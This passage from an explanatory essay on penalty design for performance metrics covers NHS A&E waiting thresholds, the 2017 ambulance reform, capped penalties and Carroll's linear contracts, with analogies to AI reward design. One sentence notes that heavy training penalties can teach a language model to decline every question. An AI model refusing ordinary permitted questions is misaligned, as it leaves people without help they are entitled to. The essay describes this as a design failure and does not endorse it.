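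The backstop changes when the hospital can prolong B's wait without penalty, but such periods remain. Further delay carries no penalty until the wait approaches hour 12, a large penalty around that point, and none afterward. In practice the pressure starts a little earlier, because staff don't know exactly when a bed will become available. If an hour's delay at hour nine raises B's chance of staying past hour 12 from 30% to 45%, the hospital loses 1.5 points on average.

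The designer could add more backstops. With one every hour, each worth two points, the rule would be almost the same as a linear penalty, but staff might rush before each one. If the hospital already records exact times, it is simpler to deduct points in proportion to the time.

Current English policy relies on thresholds. According to NHS Providers, every trust should reach 82% on the four-hour measure by March 2027, up from 78%. This lets a trust keep fewer patients past four hours, but it adds no penalty for B's eighth hour. NHS England has also promised fewer 12-hour waits over the next three years, but RCEM's *NHSE’s three-year healthcare plan ‘offers no meaningful roadmap’ to tackle long waits* (2025) points out that it has not committed to a number.

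### Gaps that a different penalty can't close

None of these rules helps if the score leaves out B's stay, or whatever happens after B goes home. Those gaps need other repairs.

Counting open cases as well as finished ones stops an agent from hiding a failure by leaving the case open. The incomplete standard did this for planned treatment. An A&E department could likewise record everybody present at midnight. But if it recorded only whether each patient was past four hours, another hour's wait for B would still not worsen its figures, so it would also have to record how long each patient had waited.

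Measuring the expected size of the harm instead of its frequency makes further harm count even after a case has passed a threshold. Suppose the limit is four hours, and ten patients leave one department at hour 5 while five leave another at hour 20. The first department has twice as many breaches, but its patients spent a total of 10 hours past the limit, compared with 80 at the second. A limit on expected loss similarly accounts for the size of an investor's losses, and a robot's designer can apply the idea by penalizing the robot for each broken vase.

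If a metric counts repeated events only once, the designer can change it to count every event, but one patient may then dominate the results. If a hospital discharges 50 patients and one of them returns six times, counting every return raises the hospital's rate by 12 percentage points instead of 2. Counting up to three returns per patient would limit the rise to 6 points, and only the fourth and later returns would not affect the rate.

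A designer can lengthen the observation window, or split it as the US transplant network does with the first year. The designer can also make the date of the check unpredictable. If a £1.2 million award depends only on a trust's results in March, a bad July costs the trust nothing. If officials instead draw the month by lot after the year has ended, each month has a one in twelve chance of deciding the award, so on average £100,000 of it depends on July's results. A one-month surge, like the one Boothman and colleagues found at one trust, would then usually be wasted. The draw has to come at the end because if officials announced in May that they had picked April, results in the other eleven months would not affect the award.

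When officials already have figures for every month, it is better to use all of them, because picking one month at random adds luck but no incentive. Random checks are more useful when checking is expensive. For example, ambulance services report on the care of older people who fall and don't need to go to hospital. According to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), a service with more than 300 eligible patients in a month reports on 300 chosen at random. If there were 600, each patient's care would have a 50% chance of counting.

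Following up on transplant patients at a random date between six months and three years after surgery would remove the special value of day 365. But it would also spread the pressure to prolong unwanted treatment over a longer period, and the metric would still not count harm after three years.

When a label takes patients out of the count, it can also help to have auditors read the notes of a random sample of those excluded. Alternatively, the designer can add a second measure that covers everybody and make the reward depend on both. For example, a nursing home might earn a good rating for low antipsychotic use only if use among all residents, including those with a schizophrenia diagnosis, was also reasonable.

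A second measure is useful for long waits too, but a pass-or-fail condition creates another threshold. Suppose a trust can win a four-hour award only if no more than 10% of its patients wait 12 hours over the year, and it sees the same number of patients each month. If the figure is 15% after ten months, two months without any 12-hour waits would bring it down only to 12.5%, so the trust has already lost the award.

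The designer could instead reduce the award by 5% of its full value for every percentage point of patients who wait 12 hours. A trust at 15% would still have a quarter of the award left to lose. The award would reach zero at 20%, and some trusts would be past even that limit. Boothman and colleagues report that one of the 20 trusts that improved most on 12-hour waits in 2024/25 still averaged 20.6%.

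The designer can raise the cap for an organisation already at its maximum penalty, or carry the excess into the next year. A hospital whose readmissions would justify a 3.4% payment cut could lose 3% now and 0.4% later, so each readmission would still cost it money. But if the carried-over penalties grew faster than the hospital could ever pay them off, further readmissions would again cost it nothing.

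### The English ambulance reform of 2017

Until 2017, ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of "red" calls within eight minutes. England then replaced this pass mark with average and percentile response times. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for its board, describes the problems the pass mark caused.

Red calls made up just under half of ambulance work. The other "green" calls had no national limit, and some of these patients waited six hours or more. If nobody could reach a red patient in a remote village within eight minutes, the call already counted as a failure, and a service could fail one red call in four and still meet the standard. A paramedic arriving by motorbike or car could also stop the clock, so any further wait for an ambulance to take the patient to hospital didn't affect the eight-minute result.

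As a backstop, services had to get a vehicle that could carry the patient to 95% of these calls within 19 minutes, but that clock started only when somebody requested such a vehicle. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) estimated that more than a million people a year had a "hidden wait" after the eight-minute target was met. Services sometimes sent three or four vehicles to one call to be sure of meeting the eight-minute target, and a quarter of vehicles turned back before arriving. Keogh had also complained that in the rush to meet the target, services classed many non-urgent calls as red, which tied up ambulances that more urgent patients needed.

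The new system has four main categories of call. Ambulance services should reach the most serious calls, Category 1, in seven minutes on average, and nine out of ten of them within 15 minutes. The clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives. The board paper recommended an average because it would ensure that "every patient counts".

To see why both numbers matter, suppose a service answers ten calls, nine of them in 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 minutes.

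| Tenth call | Within eight minutes | 90th centile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 80% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 43 minutes | 80% | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |

The 90th centile is the time within which nine in ten patients get a response. Ministers said that the average and the 90th centile would help to manage "tail" waits, according to Parallel Parliament (2017). But the tenth of patients who wait longest can wait any length of time without changing the 90th centile, so an extra half hour for the last patient raises only the average. For the two least urgent categories, the board paper proposed a 90th-centile standard and no average, so making those patients wait even longer would still not affect whether the service met the standard.

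#### What the trials tested

*Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) assessed the trials that preceded the reform. In the first phase, call handlers had extra time to work out what was wrong before sending a vehicle, except for the most urgent calls. The researchers compared these services with others that hadn't changed, using data from October 2014 to March 2016. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, five didn't change significantly and two got worse, both for green calls. The researchers estimated that the change would free more than 10,000 vehicle responses a week across England.

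The second phase tried new call categories in three services. Performance stayed fairly stable in those services but kept getting worse in services that used the old system. But there was no proper comparison group, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't call the new model "better" or "worse".

The West Midlands, one of the three trial services, compared rural and urban waits on a measure covering 95% of patients. Rural patients had waited 5.5 minutes longer than urban ones under the old system, and they waited 7.5 minutes less under the new one. Services would be expected to neglect rural patients under an eight-minute pass mark. Across all three services, though, Turner and colleagues found mixed results, with faster responses in some rural areas and clear pressure in cities.

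The trials are good evidence for letting call handlers take longer, but very weak evidence for preferring averages to pass marks, because neither phase was designed to compare the two. A separate review produced the new measures.

#### Since the reform

The average Category 1 response time was exactly eight minutes in July 2026, and ambulance services haven't met the seven-minute standard since April 2021. The 90th centile was 14 minutes 23 seconds, and services have met the 15-minute standard for it every month since December 2024. So services are not improving the average by leaving late patients to wait even longer, at least among the fastest nine in ten responses. However, the national figure is an average of each service's own 90th centile, so it can meet the standard even when one service is much slower.

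Category 2 covers emergencies such as strokes, and its average response time should be 18 minutes. NHS England has temporarily relaxed this to 30 minutes. The average was 32 minutes 43 seconds in December 2025, according to NHS Providers, and fell to 24 minutes 27 seconds in April 2026, the fastest in five years. By July it had risen to 29 minutes 49 seconds. The goal is 25 minutes for 2026/27 and 18 minutes by 2028/29.

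These figures can't show whether the reform shortened the longest waits, because the old and new categories contain different patients, demand has grown, and the pandemic came in between. With an average, every delay affects the result, but using one doesn't increase the number of ambulances.

### Why designers cap penalties

A penalty without a limit can ruin an agent that has only been unlucky. Suppose a hospital pays £50 for every hour a patient stays beyond the first four. A norovirus outbreak closes two wards, and 600 patients each wait ten hours longer. The hospital owes £300,000 for something that better management could only partly have prevented, and has less to spend on its next patients. Holmström's formula for the best share of output allows for such luck by weakening the incentive.

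Heavy penalties can also make agents avoid difficult cases. Suppose a hospital earns £4,000 from operating on a frail patient who has a 5% chance of a terrible complication. If the penalty for the complication is capped at £20,000, it costs the hospital £1,000 per operation on average, so the hospital operates. If the penalty can reach £200,000, the average cost is £10,000, so the hospital turns the patient away. The patient may do worse without the operation, but the hospital's score doesn't include that harm. Heavy penalties in AI training can similarly teach a language model to decline every question.

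A few extreme cases can dominate the result. Suppose 99 patients leave A&E after three hours and one stays for 72 hours because no psychiatric bed is available anywhere. That patient raises the average stay by 41 minutes. Under the squared penalty, the patient adds 4,624 points, as much as 289 patients who leave at hour eight. Managers might spend all their time on that one case. It might also be a recording error, since a clerk who forgets to record a departure produces the same figure.

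Falsifying the record also becomes more tempting. Recording a 23-hour stay as less than four hours saves the hospital 10 points under the single threshold and 361 under the squared penalty.

Waiting time is also only a rough measure of harm. Keeping someone with a sprained ankle waiting from hour nine to hour ten adds 11 points under the squared penalty, while delaying a new stroke patient by an hour adds none. A steep penalty on waiting could therefore push staff to treat people in order of arrival, which would be dangerous.

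Designers can respond by adding exceptions and rules, but people can game those too. BMJ Group's summary of Edwards's editorial on hospital targets warns of an "arms race" of increasingly complex rules. For ambulance measures, NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2026) lists changes that restrict which questions can identify a Category 1 call and when staff may restart a patient's clock. It is unclear whether these changes were a response to gaming or to honest differences in recording.

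These are strong objections to the squared penalty and a good reason to limit what an agent can lose. They are a much weaker defence of the single threshold, which sets the limit extremely low, since the penalty reaches its maximum one second after the fourth hour. A cap that few patients ever reach can still protect a hospital from ruin.

### Paying a fixed share

There is also a positive argument for charging the same amount for every hour, which starts from the fact that a designer can't list everything an agent might do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asked what an employer should pay an agent when the employer knows some of the agent's possible actions but not what others exist, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

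Suppose the employer knows one action that produces £900 and costs the agent £100. If the agent receives a third of the output, this action leaves the agent with £200. The agent will switch to an action the employer doesn't know about only if it expects to have at least £200 left after costs, so its expected pay is at least £200. The employer keeps twice what it pays out, so it can expect at least £400, whatever action the agent finds.

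In general, if the agent receives a share $\alpha$ and the known actions are worth $V_A$ to the agent, the employer's expected payoff is at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V_A.$$

If the employer instead pays a £300 bonus for producing at least £600, the known action still leaves the agent with £200. But the agent might discover a free method that produces £600 slightly more than two times in three and nothing otherwise. The method would earn the agent slightly more than £200 on average and reduce the employer's payoff to about £200. It is attractive because the agent is paid the same for producing nothing as for producing £599. With a one-third share, the method would earn the agent only about £133, so the agent wouldn't use it.

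Carroll proves that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, start from the closely related idea that linear contracts are reliable because they give the same incentive at every point. In their model, the agent sees good or bad luck before deciding how hard to work, much as a hospital manager knows the morning has gone badly before deciding what to do in the afternoon.

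The result also extends to more than one measure. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) shows that a fixed price for each measured outcome gives the best guarantee if the employer knows only the average results of each action. A designer could in principle set one price for an hour's wait and another for a readmission.

The result has several limits:

- The employer must really be uncertain about a wide range of actions. If it knows them all, the best contract usually isn't linear, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that the most an employer can lose by using a linear one grows with the number of actions.
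- Neither side minds risk, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons for capping penalties.
- The agent's pay can't fall below a fixed minimum. Without that limit, the employer could simply sell the whole business to the agent.
- Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a great deal from bad actions, such as stealing all the output.
- The guarantee is the best among contracts that don't involve chance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that an employer can usually do better by choosing at random between linear contracts.

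The employer also has to measure everything it values. A fixed price per hour would not stop a hospital from sending patients home too early, and it would reward the hospital for recording false departure times.

The minimum on pay matters most for further harm. In Carroll's contract, pay reaches that minimum only at the worst possible outcome, so a worse outcome always means lower pay. If a hospital's bonus falls linearly to zero by the time a patient reaches hour 14, the bonus gives the hospital no incentive to prevent harm after that. To apply Carroll's result properly, the designer would have to spread the bonus over the whole range of possible harm, which would reduce the penalty for each hour.

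### Can a capped score avoid a flat tail?

If the total penalty is capped, a designer can keep a fixed penalty on every further hour of harm only if the harm itself has a limit. Suppose a hospital can lose at most 20 points for any one patient. Then at most 20 hours of that patient's stay can carry a full one-point penalty, however the designer distributes the points. If a stay can continue indefinitely, the penalty for another hour must eventually approach zero.

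The cost doesn't have to reach zero. If $x$ is the number of hours past four, the penalty could be

$$20\left(1 - e^{-x/8}\right).$$

The penalty would then be 1.6 points for the hour from 7 to 8, 0.6 for the hour from 15 to 16, and 0.2 for the hour from 23 to 24. The later penalties are so small that a small gain elsewhere would outweigh them. Relative reachability has the same weakness after the first few broken vases.

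A penalty deters further delay only while the penalty for each additional hour exceeds what the agent gains by waiting. Suppose the hospital gains half a point for each additional hour it leaves B. The curved penalty stops outweighing that gain at about hour 17, and the capped linear penalty at hour 14. A flat rate of just over half a point per hour would outweigh it until almost hour 44. If the maximum total penalty is $K$ and the agent gains $b$ from each hour, no penalty can outweigh the gain for more than $K/b$ hours, which is 40 hours here.

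The flat rate deters neglect for the longest, but it depends on the designer knowing $b$. If an hour's neglect is actually worth 0.6 points to the hospital, the flat rate deters nothing, whereas the capped linear penalty still works until hour 14. A designer who is unsure should probably set a higher rate and accept that it will stop working sooner, particularly if very few patients stay that long.

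The designer can also reduce $b$. If the hospital kept a few beds for patients who had already waited eight hours, moving B into one of them wouldn't make A breach, so the hospital would gain very little by leaving B in the corridor. This costs money, because some of those beds would sometimes be empty, but it doesn't require a larger penalty.

A designer could also renew the cap each day. If the hospital could lose up to 20 points per patient per day, instead of 20 per patient in total, an hour on the second day would count again. The hospital's total loss over a long stay would then have no limit, but it would build up slowly enough for managers to react.

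If none of this is enough, someone else can take over the decision. After 12 hours, a senior doctor who isn't judged by the four-hour score could decide who gets the next bed. A delivery robot could hand control to a person after its first collision, if waiting in the road for that person is safer than driving on.
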